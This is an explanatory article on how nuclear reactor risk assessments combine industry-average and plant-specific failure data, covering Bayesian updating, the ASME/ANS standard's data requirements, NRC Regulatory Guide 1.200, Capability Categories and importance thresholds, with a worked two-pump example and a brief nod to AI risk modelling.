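# When nuclear risk models must update generic failure data with plant-specific evidence, and what similar rules could require of AI risk models

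## Why reactor risk models combine industry data with a plant's own record

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model of a nuclear power plant that lists the ways an accident could unfold and calculates how often to expect each one. Outside the United States, it is usually called a probabilistic safety assessment. The engineer F. R. Farmer proposed the general framework in 1967. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, published the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear plants in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*.

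PRAs come in three levels. Level 1 covers accidents up to the point of core damage, Level 2 adds the release of radioactive material, and Level 3 adds the resulting harm to people and land. The main result of a Level 1 PRA is the core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the fuel. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.) Analysts need hundreds of failure rates for pumps, valves, generators and other equipment to calculate the CDF, but a single plant has too little operating experience to measure most of them.

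Accident counts alone, without equipment failure data, are too sparse to give a precise estimate of core damage frequency (CDF). In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) estimated CDF this way for American light-water reactors, which had suffered one core damage accident, at Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. Their estimate was roughly one accident in 3,300 reactor-years, with a 90 percent uncertainty range from one in 1,250 to one in 100,000.

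The count also treats all reactors as identical. In recent PRA results for 61 American units, Siu and colleagues found CDFs from about one in 10,000 reactor-years to one in 250,000, with a median near one in 20,000. That median lies inside the range from the accident count, so the two methods are consistent. But the count can't distinguish a good plant from a poor one, or show how adding a pump would change a plant's risk. Siu and colleagues still see some use in it, because a large gap between the two kinds of estimate should prompt PRA analysts to re-examine their models.

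### A reactor with two standby pumps

Take a reactor that loses heat through its steam generators, and suppose that the normal supply of water to them fails. The reactor shuts down, but the fuel goes on giving off heat. Two standby pumps can supply the water instead, and either one is enough. If both fail, the fuel overheats. (A real plant has other ways to cool the core, which this example leaves out.)

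In PRA, the loss of the normal supply is called the initiating event. Analysts draw the plant's possible responses as an event tree, which branches wherever a system could work or fail. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence, as NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* explains, and some paths end in safe recovery and others in core damage. A fault tree then breaks a system's failure down into combinations of smaller failures. The smallest ones, such as one pump failing to start, are called basic events, and each has its own probability.

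Those probabilities come from parameters. The example needs three, and the values here are invented round numbers.

| Parameter | Value | Use in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of losing the normal water supply | 0.1 per reactor-year | How often the plant needs the standby pumps |
| Failure of a pump to start | 2 per 1,000 demands | Used directly as a probability |
| Failure of a running pump | 4 per 100,000 hours | Multiplied by the hours the pump must run |

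A pump that has to run for 24 hours has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down in that time. Adding the 2 in 1,000 chance of a failed start gives 3 in 1,000 for each pump. Both pumps then fail about 9 times in every million times the plant needs them. The plant needs them once in ten years on average, so this sequence contributes 0.9 core damage accidents per million reactor-years. A full PRA repeats the calculation for many sequences and adds up the frequencies of those that end in core damage to get the CDF.

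Multiplying the two pumps' failure probabilities is valid only if the pumps fail independently. One wrongly set valve might disable both, and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* notes that analysts pay particular attention to such problems.

The two pump parameters have different units because a pump can fail to start or fail while running. A standby pump is idle most of the time, so it first has to start when the plant needs it. Analysts measure this risk by dividing the number of failed starts by the number of attempts, which they call demands. Once the pump has started, they measure failures per hour of running. If a plant tests its pump for a few minutes every month, the tests produce many demands but almost no running hours, so analysts can learn a fair amount from them about the first parameter and almost nothing about the second. Idaho National Laboratory's *Enhanced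 Component Performance Study*, which covers motor-driven pumps at American plants from 1998 to 2022, also separates standby pump failures in the first hour of running from later ones.

### Ten years without a failure

Suppose the plant has started one of its pumps once a month for ten years, and the pump has never failed to start. Dividing zero failures by 120 demands gives a failure probability of zero. Using that figure in the model would mean assuming that the pump will always start, which is unrealistic.

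The pump's record of 120 starts in a decade without a failure is decent evidence that it isn't very unreliable, but very weak evidence on whether it is good or mediocre. A pump that fails 2 times per 1,000 demands has about a 79 percent chance of producing that record. The chance is about 49 percent at 6 failures per 1,000 and roughly 9 percent at 20 per 1,000. At 2 failures per 1,000 demands and one test a month, the average wait for a single failure is over forty years.

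The remedy is to use experience from other plants. PRA analysts use the term "generic data" for failure data or estimates drawn from many plants, and "plant-specific data" for the failures, demands and operating hours recorded at the plant they are modelling. The NRC's course lecture *Evidence and Estimation* points out that people who build fault trees tend to use "data" for the numbers that go into the model, while people who estimate those numbers use it for the raw observations behind them. Generic data may therefore be either raw failure reports or an estimate already made from them.

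The standard source of such estimates for American reactors is a set of industry-wide averages, which the NRC uses in its own models of the country's commercial plants. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) contains the 2020 update. Because the data come from the whole fleet, the average for a common pump is based on far more starts than one plant could make in its lifetime.

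### What an industry average leaves out

Pooling data makes sense only if the things being pooled are alike in relevant ways, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. Siu and colleagues reject it for whole plants because design and operation differ too much and because plants have changed in response to accidents and to PRAs. They accept it for components as "approximately valid". They have some evidence for this, since the NRC compared the operating record of selected components with the values in earlier PRAs and found the two generally consistent.

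An industry average can be correct for the industry and still be several times too high or too low for a particular pump. One pump may draw clean water and another water with grit in it. Two plants may own the same model but maintain it on different schedules, or one of them may have an unusual design that barely figures in the average. An analyst couldn't detect these differences from the average alone.

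The average also depends on which years of data it includes. Earlier versions of the American estimates typically used data from 1998 onwards. According to NRC's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates*, the 2020 update used the most recent 15 years instead, because performance had kept improving and the industry had asked for figures that reflected this. A shorter period makes the average more current but bases it on fewer failures.

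NRC policy is against avoiding this work by choosing a failure rate that is surely too high. Since 1995 the agency has asked for PRAs that are as realistic as practicable, with caution added later, when someone makes a decision based on the results. Its advisory committee on reactor safeguards warned in 1991 that if analysts put conservative assumptions into a PRA and regulators then use the result conservatively, "self-deception can result, or resources can be squandered." Owners and inspectors also use PRAs to rank equipment by its importance to safety, so one inflated failure rate can put the wrong pump at the top of the list.

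### Starting from the industry and correcting for the plant

The accepted way to combine the two sources is Bayesian updating, which uses Bayes' theorem to revise a probability distribution when new evidence comes in. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses what they believe about the parameter before looking at the plant's own record. The prior is usually based on generic data. The analyst then updates it with the evidence in the plant's record, say 120 demands and no failures, and the result is called the posterior.

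Whether the pump starts tomorrow is a matter of chance, even for someone who knows its failure probability exactly. The analyst is also unsure what that probability is, and the prior and posterior describe this second uncertainty. A prior for the pump might centre on 2 failures per 1,000 demands and give some weight to values several times lower or higher.

To update the prior, the analyst calculates how probable the plant's record would be under each possible failure rate. Rates that make the record likely gain weight, and the others lose it. After 120 starts without a failure, the weight on 20 failures per 1,000 falls considerably and the weight on 1 per 1,000 rises slightly. The posterior is then somewhat below the industry average but well above zero. If the pump had failed three times in those 120 starts, the posterior would have moved upwards, by an amount that depends on how tightly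 the prior was concentrated around the average.

The more evidence a plant's own record contains, the less the estimate depends on industry data. The NRC lecture illustrates this with two records that have the same rate, one event in 10 years and ten events in 100 years. Reasonable priors lead to much the same posterior with the longer record, but the choice of prior matters a lot with the shorter one. If the prior is too broad, analysts discard knowledge they had and the results are too pessimistic. A prior that is too narrow hardly lets the plant's record change the estimate, however bad that record is. The lecture's example of such an overconfident prior puts 90% of its weight between 0.2 and 0.4 events a year when the observed rate is 0.1.

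Priors can also come from expert judgment instead of failure data. In early PRAs, experts estimated many of the initiating event frequencies. Siu and colleagues report that later statistical analysis gave lower figures, so the experts had tended to be pessimistic. They could as easily have been too optimistic, and nobody could have detected either error without the operating record.

### Why a regulator cares about one failure rate

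Plant owners use PRAs to support requests to change their operating conditions. One example in the NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* is a request to keep an emergency diesel generator out of service for longer than the licence allows, usually to repair it while the reactor runs. Other requests concern how often a plant must test its equipment, or which components need the strictest quality controls. The NRC also uses PRAs, for instance to judge how serious an inspection finding is.

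The two-pump reactor shows how the outcome of such a request can depend on a single parameter. Suppose the owner wants to service one pump during operation, which would take it out of use for one extra day a year. If the water supply were lost that day, only the other pump could prevent core damage. The extra day raises the CDF by about 0.8 accidents per million reactor-years if the pumps fail to start 2 times per 1,000 demands, and by about 1.9 if they fail 6 times per 1,000.

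The NRC's guidance on such changes, Regulatory Guide 1.174, uses an increase of one per million reactor-years as the threshold for a small change. A threefold difference in one failure rate determines which side of that threshold the request falls on, and ten years of pump tests without a failure could hardly have detected that difference. The NRC also considers safety margins and whether the plant keeps several independent layers of protection. But an owner who could choose freely between the industry's figure and the plant's own would still have a good deal of influence over the decision.

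American practice therefore does not leave the choice to the owner. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) publish a standard for PRAs, with requirements set at graded levels called Capability Categories. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.200 explains how a plant can use that standard and a review by independent experts to show that its PRA is good enough. The NRC says its staff can then focus on the key assumptions and the weak points the reviewers found, rather than examine the whole model in depth.

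AI risk modelers also have little direct evidence, because the accidents that worry them most have happened rarely or never. Reactor rules have to specify when a generic estimate is good enough on its own, when a plant must update it with its own record, and who checks that the analysts chose correctly.

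## How the standard and Regulatory Guide 1.200 work together

An owner who wants to support a request with a PRA has four documents to consult. One NRC guide covers the kind of change the owner wants to make, and another, Regulatory Guide 1.200, covers the quality of the PRA. The ASME/ANS standard contains the detailed requirements, and a guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, describes how independent reviewers check a PRA against those requirements.

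For example, the owner of the two-pump reactor might want to service one pump while the reactor runs. The plant's licence limits how long a pump may be out of use, and Regulatory Guide 1.177 covers changes to such limits. The owner uses that guide to work out which PRA results the NRC will want and which parts of the model produce them. This request may need only part of the model, whereas sorting all the plant's equipment by its importance to safety would need the whole model. Finally, the owner decides which requirements of the standard each relevant part has to meet, and how strictly.

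### The three parts of the NRC framework

The current version of the guide, Revision 3, is NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020). It applies to light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. It covers the "base PRA", the owner's standing model of the plant as built and operated. For the pump request, the owner would set one pump in the base PRA to "out of service" for an extra day a year and compare the results.

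The NRC's framework for accepting a base PRA has three parts:

- the NRC staff's own position on what a PRA should contain
- a consensus standard that the staff have endorsed
- a peer review, in which qualified outsiders compare the PRA with the standard

The staff position is quite general. For parameter estimates, NRC asks analysts to use plant-specific and generic data "as applicable", keep the estimates consistent with component boundaries, and describe the uncertainty. Analysts should include the plant's own history "when it is of sufficient quality". An analyst with 120 pump starts and no failures could not tell from this whether to update the industry average.

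The 2009 edition of the standard fills that gap with 33 numbered requirements for data analysis. The regulator also needs to know whether the analysts followed the standard, and the NRC staff mostly rely on the peer review for that check.

### A voluntary guide with a strong incentive

Regulatory guides are not regulations, so an owner may use a different method and try to persuade the NRC that the method gives a sufficient basis for the decision. The standard is full of "shall" and "requirement", and the NRC staff repeat those words when they endorse it, but the NRC explains that this language does not make compliance mandatory.

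Plant owners have an incentive to follow the standard because doing so shortens the NRC's review. If the relevant parts of a PRA meet the endorsed standard, including the staff's amendments to it, the NRC assumes the analysis is technically correct. Its staff may still audit the base model, but they should not need to examine it in detail. An owner who departs from the standard must show either that the alternative is equivalent or that the difference leaves the important accident sequences and contributors unchanged. The usual evidence is a sensitivity study, in which analysts rerun the model with a different assumption and see how the results change. The NRC may also review new methods and unusual requests in more depth.

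Some owners have less choice about having a PRA. A company with a combined licence, which covers both building and operating a reactor, must by regulation produce a Level 1 and Level 2 PRA. It must cover every initiating event and operating mode for which the NRC has endorsed a standard by one year before the planned loading of fuel. The company must then upgrade the PRA every four years to meet standards endorsed since. So when the NRC staff endorse a standard for a new kind of accident, most owners can choose whether to use it, but combined-licence holders must extend their models.

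### High-level and supporting requirements

The 2009 edition covers Level 1 PRAs and a limited part of Level 2, the frequency of large early releases of radioactive material. It has ten parts. Part 1 contains the general requirements, and most of the others each cover one type of hazard, such as fires, floods, earthquakes or high winds. The data requirements are in Part 2, which covers internal events, mainly equipment failures and human errors inside the plant. These requirements also affect fire and flood models, because analysts usually build those by modifying the internal events model.

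Each area of work has a few high-level requirements, which state its objectives in general terms. Each high-level requirement has supporting requirements (SRs), which are the minimum that analysts have to do to achieve the objective. Data analysis has five high-level requirements. In the code DA-D1, "DA" stands for data analysis, "D" for the high-level requirement and "1" for the first SR under it.

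| Group | What analysts have to do | SRs in the 2009 edition |
|---|---|---|
| DA-A | Define each parameter, including what counts as part of the component | 4 |
| DA-B | Group components for a shared estimate only if their design, environment and use are alike enough | 2 |
| DA-C | Choose generic estimates and collect plant data that fit those definitions and groups | 16 |
| DA-D | Estimate each parameter from generic and plant-specific evidence, and describe its uncertainty | 8 |
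| DA-E | Document the work | 3 |

Almost half of the requirements cover choosing and collecting data. Only eight cover the estimate itself, and one of these, DA-D1, governs when a plant must update a generic figure with its own data.

The standard mostly specifies what analysts must achieve and leaves the method to them, so two competent teams can make different assumptions about the same plant and both comply. Because this limits what compliance proves, the NRC staff still review key assumptions even when a PRA meets every requirement.

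A single data SR may apply to hundreds of parameters, so NRC allows for occasional mistakes. It treats the SR as met if the analysts satisfied it in most cases and the exceptions were isolated mistakes. The SR is not met if the failure is systematic, for example if the analysts never defined the boundaries of any component. In both cases, they must correct each lapse or show that it does not affect the request, and keep a record of it.

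### What the Capability Categories measure

Analysts can meet many of the SRs at more than one level. The 2009 edition has three levels, called Capability Categories, numbered I to III from least to most demanding. Category II corresponds to current good practice in the industry. The categories differ in level of detail, plant specificity and realism.

The fire requirements show most clearly how the level of detail differs between categories. Analysts may drop parts of the plant from the detailed fire model if fires there contribute little risk. For Category II, the dropped parts must together contribute less than 10 percent of the core damage frequency from fires. For Category III the limit is 1 percent, so analysts have to model many more rooms in detail.

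Plant specificity is the extent to which the model uses information from the plant itself instead of generic information. It covers the choice between an industry-average failure rate and one updated with plant data, as well as other inputs such as the plant's procedures and maintenance practices.

Realism concerns how closely the model follows the plant's expected response to an accident. In the two-pump reactor, either pump can supply enough water. If the analysts had not calculated this and had cautiously assumed that the plant needs both, the model would count the failure of either pump as core damage. The chance of either pump failing is about 6 in 1,000, compared with 9 in a million for both. The model would then estimate that the sequence contributes about 600 core damage accidents per million reactor-years, while the realistic model gives 0.9. A more accurate failure rate for the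 pumps could not correct an error that large.

Categories apply to individual SRs, so the phrase "a Category II PRA" makes little sense unless every relevant SR reaches that level. The category an SR must reach depends on the request. NRC expects Category II to be enough for most uses, and in some uses it accepts Category I for some requirements. An owner who submits a request must identify any part of the PRA that falls below the level needed for that request.

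The NRC staff also warn owners not to assume that good practice is always sufficient. For example, analysts don't normally include pipe failures in a base PRA. This omission doesn't matter for most requests, but an owner who wants to inspect pipes less often can't use a model without pipe failures to justify the change, however well the model meets the standard elsewhere.

The owner of the two-pump reactor would therefore plan to meet Category II for the pump parameters, which largely determine the result. Category I might be enough for a valve that plays no part in the request.

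### How the NRC amends the standard

The NRC endorses the standard subject to changes set out in an appendix to the guide, where its staff take one of three positions on each requirement. "No objection" means that they accept the text as written. A clarification means that they accept the requirement but find the wording unclear, and give their own reading. A qualification means that they have a technical concern and change the requirement to address it. The staff show their changes as additions and deletions in the text of the standard, so an owner can see the exact wording that applies.

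Of the 33 data requirements, the staff left 31 alone. They amended the other two and added one of their own, and all three changes bear on how analysts use plant and industry data:

- **DA-D1.** The published text let analysts combine the two sources by Bayesian updating "or equivalent statistical process". The staff removed the alternative because no other approved process was available.
- **DA-C15.** This SR covers data on repairs, which analysts need if they want to count on someone fixing a failed component in time. They could use plant-specific experience "or" industry experience. The staff saw that an analyst might read this as permission to set the plant's own record aside. In their version, analysts start with the plant's experience and add the industry's when it is insufficient, as they expect it will be for components such as pumps.
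- **DA-D9.** The standard told analysts to collect repair data but contained no requirement to calculate anything from them. The staff added one, under which analysts estimate the probability that a repair comes too late to prevent core damage.

The labels are a poor guide to how much a change matters. The staff call the change to DA-D1 a clarification, but it rules out every method but one. Here the NRC comes close to telling analysts how to do the work, which the standard otherwise avoids.

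Another "clarification" corrects the limits on how much fire risk analysts can drop. The published limits were relative to the core damage frequency from internal events, and the staff made them relative to the frequency from fires. For a plant with a frequency of 20 per million reactor-years from internal events and 5 from fires, analysts could have dropped fires contributing up to 2 per million under the published 10 percent limit, or 40 percent of the fire risk. The amended limit would be 0.5 per million.

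Other amendments turn a "should" into a "shall", or raise a threshold from 90 to 95 percent, so an owner could meet the published standard in full and still fall short of the version the NRC accepts. The staff also decline to take a position on nearly all the documents that the standard cites, so analysts can't assume the NRC approves a method just because it appears in one of them.

### Which edition counts

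ASME published the first edition of the standard in 2002, and new versions of the standard and the guide have alternated since then. The guide's revision dates come from NRC's list of power reactor guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*.

| Year | Standard | Regulatory Guide 1.200 |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | First edition, from ASME alone, for internal events at full power | |
| 2004 | | Original version, for trial use |
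| 2005 | Addendum to the ASME standard | |
| 2007 | | Revision 1 |
| 2009 | Joint ASME/ANS edition, which also covers fires, earthquakes and other hazards | Revision 2, which endorses the 2009 edition |
| 2013 | Addendum to the joint standard | |
| 2020 | | Revision 3, which keeps the 2009 edition |
| 2022 | Major revision, without Category III | |
| 2024 | Mostly editorial revision | |

Revision 3 still endorses the 2009 edition. Apart from some definitions, the NRC staff carried over their earlier endorsement unchanged, so the data requirements that the NRC accepts have been the same since March 2009. The staff did not endorse the 2013 addendum as a whole. They endorsed only an alternative set of earthquake requirements that ASME and ANS issued in 2017 for use with it. Revision 3 also added rules for newly developed methods, which need their own peer review before an owner relies on them.

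There is little sign that editions newer than the endorsed one changed the data rules much. *ANS Standards Committee publishes joint ASME/ANS standard* (American Nuclear Society, 2024) lists the significant changes made in 2022, including the removal of Category III, new requirements for newly developed methods, and an appendix on the meaning of the verbs used in the requirements. It lists no change to data analysis. Smaller changes of wording are still possible, so an analyst who used the 2022 text would have to compare it with the endorsed edition SR by SR. The 2024 edition expanded only two SRs, both on human reliability, and otherwise made editorial corrections.

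Dropping Category III probably matters little to most owners, because the NRC already expected Category II to be enough for most purposes. A plant that had met some requirements at Category III would keep its better model but lose the formal label.

As of December 2026, NRC does not appear to have endorsed either of the newer editions. In March 2025, it was planning the next revision of the guide, in which it expected to endorse the 2022 edition and separate standards for Level 2 PRAs, advanced light-water reactors, and reactors at low power or shut down. Revision 3 was still the latest in August 2025, and NRC does not seem to have issued a Revision 4 since.

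An owner may still use the 2022 edition but has to show how that edition's criteria are consistent with the endorsed ones. If reviewers checked a PRA against the 2005 edition, NRC wants the owner to identify the differences from the 2009 edition and address them in the request.

### The parallel guide for other reactor types

Regulatory Guide 1.200 does not apply to the reactors cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt that several companies are developing. For these, the NRC modelled a second guide, Regulatory Guide 1.247, on the first and initially issued it for trial use in March 2022. Both guides combine a staff position, an endorsed standard and a peer review. Regulatory Guide 1.247 endorses a separate standard, which ASME and ANS published in 2021, and its peer review guidance is largely adapted from the light-water version.

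A PRA under this guide has a wider scope. It covers all sources of radioactive material at the plant and all operating states, and it extends to the consequences of a release. NRC also dropped the idea of a base PRA because it fits poorly with a reactor whose design is not yet final.

The guide's two-year trial began in May 2022, and in early 2024 the NRC staff decided to extend it. On August 20, 2026, the agency reissued the guide with minimal changes as Revision 1, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), again for trial use. Companies can keep using it while the staff test the remaining technical issues on real applications. Public comments closed on October 19, and a three-year trial follows. The guide will not contain final NRC positions until that trial ends and the staff have issued another draft for comment.

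A day after the reissue, the NRC asked for comments on a draft of *Evaluations of Risk Assessments for Risk-Informed Decision-Making for Regulatory Applications* (2026), which is guidance for its own reviewers. The draft covers PRAs and other systematic ways of evaluating risk, and would supplement the existing guides.

A plant with a new type of reactor at first has no operating record of its own, and the industry may have little experience with the reactor's components. In both guides, NRC therefore asks for plant-specific operating experience only if it exists. Similarly, a combined-licence holder with a new light-water reactor can meet the requirements to use plant experience only after running the reactor for some time.

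## Deciding when a generic estimate is enough

The owner of the two-pump reactor has ten years of test records for each pump, plus an industry average for pumps of that type. Under supporting requirement DA-D1, whether analysts can use the industry average alone or must combine it with the plant's record depends on the Capability Category they are aiming for and, at Category II, on how much the pump matters to the plant's calculated risk.

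### What DA-D1 requires at each category

| Capability Category | Events that need the plant's own evidence | Remaining events |
|---|---|---|
| I | Those that model unique features of the plant's design or operation | Generic data |
| II | Significant basic events | Generic data |
| III | All basic events | None |

At Category I, the analysts could use the industry average for both pumps, even though the pumps largely determine the result. They would need plant evidence only for something peculiar to the plant, such as an unusual pump design. At Category III, they would need it for every event, including the failure of a valve that has never affected a decision. Most uses call for Category II, so whether a generic estimate is enough usually depends on whether the event counts as significant. At Categories II and III, analysts combine generic and plant-specific evidence by Bayesian updating.

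In both categories, analysts may leave out the generic evidence if they can justify that the plant's own data are adequate to establish the parameter and its uncertainty. The standard sets no minimum number of failures for this, but in an example from EPRI (2013), the electric power industry's research institute, the generic data hardly affect the estimate. A group of motor-driven pumps outside the nuclear industry had failed 35 times in 456,567 hours, or 7.7 times per 100,000 hours. The generic prior was equivalent to only 0.35 failures in 17,805 hours. Combining the two gives 7.5 failures per 100,000 hours.

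Using plant data alone is riskier when analysts do it because industry data are a poor match for the plant's equipment. For instance, valves in a system that carries untreated water might fail a hundred times as often as the plant's other valves, and would then need a separate estimate. But EPRI points out that few generic sources distinguish between operating conditions. There may be no suitable industry average to combine with the plant's record, and EPRI accepts that analysts may have to use the record alone. If the record is short, the estimate will be unreliable.

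Analysts still need to update a generic estimate when the plant has recorded no failures. EPRI summarises a peer review of analysts who had skipped the update in such cases. The reviewers called this unacceptable for Category II or III, and found the analysts' justification misleading because it relied on an example with very small failure probabilities. For other components, 200 to 1,000 demands without a failure could halve the estimate. The two pumps in our example have 240 starts between them, which is within that range.

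EPRI leaves room for judgment when there is very little new evidence. If a plant's failure-free operating time equals 5 percent of the observation time behind the prior, an update lowers the estimate by only 4.8 percent, and an analyst might reasonably keep the generic estimate. A single failure in the same period would probably justify an update, at least for a component that is normally reliable.

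The plant's record also has to be good enough to use. One team took its failure counts only from an industry reporting database and the plant's maintenance-rule records. Reviewers accepted the generic data and the updating but not the claim that the results were "realistic parameter estimates". EPRI recommends adding repair records where necessary. If a plant has changed a component or the way it operates, DA-D8 limits the use of data from before the change, and analysts may have to use a generic figure instead.

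### Two measures of importance

NRC counts a basic event as significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) is above 0.005 or its risk achievement worth (RAW) is above 2. NRC's *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results* (2007) already contained these thresholds. They apply to human errors as well as equipment.

FV is the share of the CDF that comes from combinations of failures that include the event. RAW is the factor by which the CDF would rise if the event were certain to happen.

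Suppose the two-pump reactor has a total CDF of 50 per million reactor-years, close to the American median. If pump A fails to start, core damage follows only if the plant has lost its normal water supply and pump B fails too. Multiplying the frequency of losing the water supply (0.1 per reactor-year) by the failure probabilities of pump A (0.002) and pump B (0.003) gives 0.6 accidents per million reactor-years. The event's FV is 0.6 divided by 50, or 0.012. If pump A could never start, there would be 300 such accidents per million reactor-years and the total CDF would rise to about 349 per million, so the RAW is 349 divided by 50, or about 7.

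The two measures are linked. Let p be the event's probability, A × p the frequency of core damage accidents that involve the event, and B the frequency of all other core damage accidents. Then:

- CDF = A × p + B
- FV = A × p / CDF
- RAW = (A + B) / CDF = 1 − FV + FV/p

The table below applies the formula to both ways pump A can fail and to two other invented components.

| Basic event | p | FV | RAW | Significant? |
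|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A fails to start | 0.002 | 0.012 | 7.0 | Yes, by both tests |
| Pump A breaks down while running | 0.001 | 0.006 | 7.0 | Yes, by both tests |
| A valve fails to open | 0.00185 | 0.004 | 3.16 | Yes, by RAW only |
| A cooling fan fails to start | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 1.5 | No |

The valve contributes too little to the CDF to pass the FV test, but it counts as significant because the CDF would more than double if the valve were certain to fail. According to the formula, an event below the FV threshold has a RAW above 2 when its probability is smaller than its FV (to within half a percent). The RAW test therefore identifies reliable equipment that the plant could not easily do without. A component with a failure probability of one in 100,000 needs an FV only slightly above one in 100,000 to be significant. Such a component has probably never failed at the plant, so the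 update that DA-D1 then requires may barely change the estimate.

Both thresholds are relative to the plant's own CDF, so the same pump could be significant at one plant and not at another. An FV of 0.005 corresponds to 0.25 accidents per million reactor-years at the two-pump reactor, but to only 0.02 at a plant with a CDF of one in 250,000 reactor-years.

NRC also has a cumulative test for whole accident sequences, which counts as significant all those that together make up 95 percent of the core damage frequency (CDF). NRC has no such test for basic events, so at Category II analysts may use generic data for any number of events just below the thresholds, however large their combined contribution.

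### Screening events with unchecked values

Analysts need FV and RAW to decide which events require plant evidence, but at first they may have only generic values from which to calculate these measures. If an industry average is much too low for the plant, the event can look unimportant and be exempted from the check that would reveal the error.

This could happen with the fan in the table. At its generic failure probability of 0.001, the fan falls below both thresholds, so analysts can keep the generic value at Category II. If the plant's fan actually fails 20 times per 1,000 starts, accidents that involve it are 20 times as frequent as in the model, or 1 percent of the original CDF instead of 0.05 percent. The CDF rises by a little under 1 percent, so the fan's correct FV is 0.0099, which is about twice the threshold and makes the fan significant.

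The model would understate the CDF by about 0.5 accidents per million reactor-years. That error is small relative to the total, but it is half the NRC's threshold for a small increase.

The fan's RAW hardly changes, from 1.50 to 1.49. Analysts calculate RAW by setting the event's probability to 1, so their original estimate affects only the CDF they divide by. RAW mostly reflects what else has to go wrong before the event leads to core damage. In the table, one pump A event is twice as likely as the other and has twice the FV, but their RAWs are practically equal. A bad generic value can therefore badly distort an event's FV without changing its RAW much.

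Using both tests limits how much risk analysts can miss because of a bad value. If an event has a RAW of 2 or less, the CDF would at most double even if the event were certain. Its FV can then exceed 0.005 only if its true probability is above roughly 0.005. For any event, analysts can estimate the probability at which FV reaches 0.005 by dividing 0.005 by (RAW − 1). For the fan this gives 0.01, ten times the generic value. A fan that failed 20 times per 1,000 starts would fail two or three monthly tests in ten years, so the maintenance staff would probably know about the problem even if no PRA analyst had counted the failures.

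The break-even calculation assumes that only one event has the wrong value, but redundant components usually share a parameter. Suppose two fans back each other up, and each has a generic failure probability of 0.001. Accidents in which both fail make up 0.01 percent of the CDF, so each fan has an FV of 0.0001 and a RAW of 1.1. The break-even probability for one fan is 0.05, so a true value of 0.02 looks harmless. But if the true value is 0.02 for both fans, they fail together 400 times as often as in the model. Each fan's FV is then 0.038, nearly eight times the threshold.

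PRA models usually have some protection against this because they include separate events for single faults that disable several components. Such an event for the two fans would have a RAW of about 100. An analyst who had to justify its probability would have good reason to check the fans' record.

An overcautious estimate elsewhere in the model can also make a significant event look insignificant. For example, an event might have an FV of 0.008 and a RAW of 2.6. If someone assumes such a high failure rate for unrelated equipment that the CDF doubles, the event's FV falls to 0.004 and its RAW to 1.8, so it no longer counts as significant.

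For this reason, analysts requantify the model after updating, recalculating the CDF and all the importance measures with the new values. If an event has crossed a threshold, they update that event as well and run the model again. They may need several rounds before the list of significant events stops changing.

Requantifying would reveal the event hidden by the inflated failure rate if analysts had corrected that rate. It would not reveal the single fan, because nobody has compared the fan's generic value with its record. To find the fan, analysts need to check plant data for events below the thresholds, or at least ask maintenance staff which equipment gives them trouble. EPRI notes that analysts who compile plant data often find one component with a notably worse history than others of its type.

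### What a generic figure has to match

For an event below both thresholds, analysts still have to find a generic figure, and it must match the component type and the way the component fails. EPRI recommends starting with the NRC's industry averages and using other sources for components or failure modes that the averages don't cover. It also prefers public sources and sources that let a reader trace the figure to actual equipment failures.

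In its guidelines on data quantity, EPRI prefers sources with at least one failure and more than 1,000 operating hours or 100 demands. A hundred demands are too few to establish a failure probability of 2 per 1,000, so a source could meet this guideline and still be of little use for estimating how often a reliable pump fails.

Operating conditions also matter, including how the plant tests and maintains the component. If these differ from the conditions behind the generic figure, EPRI usually advises rejecting the source. When there is no alternative, analysts can use it with explicit caveats and, where needed, a sensitivity study.

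Switching to a new source of generic data can change a failure rate considerably. EPRI advises a detailed review whenever new generic data differ by more than a factor of five from the data in the plant's previous analysis. For turbine-driven standby pumps, a newer set of industry data separated failures in the first hour of running from later ones, and all the recorded failures had happened in the first hour. The rate for later hours could be a hundred times lower than the single rate analysts had used before. An analyst who applied this lower rate to the whole run, including the first hour, would make the pump look far too reliable.

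### Equipment without any data

For some components, neither the plant nor any generic source has data. Under DA-D2, analysts can then use data or estimates for the most similar equipment available, adjusted for differences if necessary, or they can use expert judgment and document the rationale for the value they choose.

Suppose the two-pump reactor's owner installs a valve with a new kind of actuator. The analysts might start from the failure rate of a conventional valve and ask what is different about the new one. Harsher conditions such as heat, humidity and vibration generally make equipment less reliable, so analysts often know which way to adjust the rate but are less likely to know by how much. Handbooks from the chemical and offshore oil industries can help, because some list failure rates separately for equipment that handles water, oil, gas or chemicals.

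An adjusted figure therefore starts from data but is partly expert judgment too. Reviewers can use the written rationale to see which comparison the analysts made and to dispute the size of an adjustment, though the rationale doesn't make the figure accurate. They have good reason to dispute the adjustment if the component turns out to have a high RAW.

### Reactors that have never operated

No part of a new reactor has an operating record. A company may need a PRA to get a design certified or obtain a combined licence, years before anyone has tested a pump at the site. At that stage the PRA represents the plant as designed. The analysts have no maintenance history or operating procedures, and they can't walk through the building to check their assumptions.

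NRC staff accept in *Assessing the Technical Adequacy of the Advanced Light-Water Reactor Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2016) that Category I is generally sufficient for these applications. They list the requirements that applicants cannot meet, or that don't apply, without plant-specific experience. The list includes 11 of the 33 data requirements, ten of them about choosing and collecting data. DA-D1 isn't listed, presumably because applicants can meet it at Category I with generic data. For the listed requirements, NRC tells applicants to use generic data and general industry practice, and to document their assumptions.

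NRC does not accept Category I for every requirement. Some requirements demand no action at that level, and whether this is safe depends on what the analysts leave out. If they don't count on operators to recover from a failure, the PRA becomes more conservative, but if they place no limits on expert judgment, the results could be too high or too low. When an omission could skew the results either way, NRC wants applicants to meet Category II, or Category III if Category II also demands no action.

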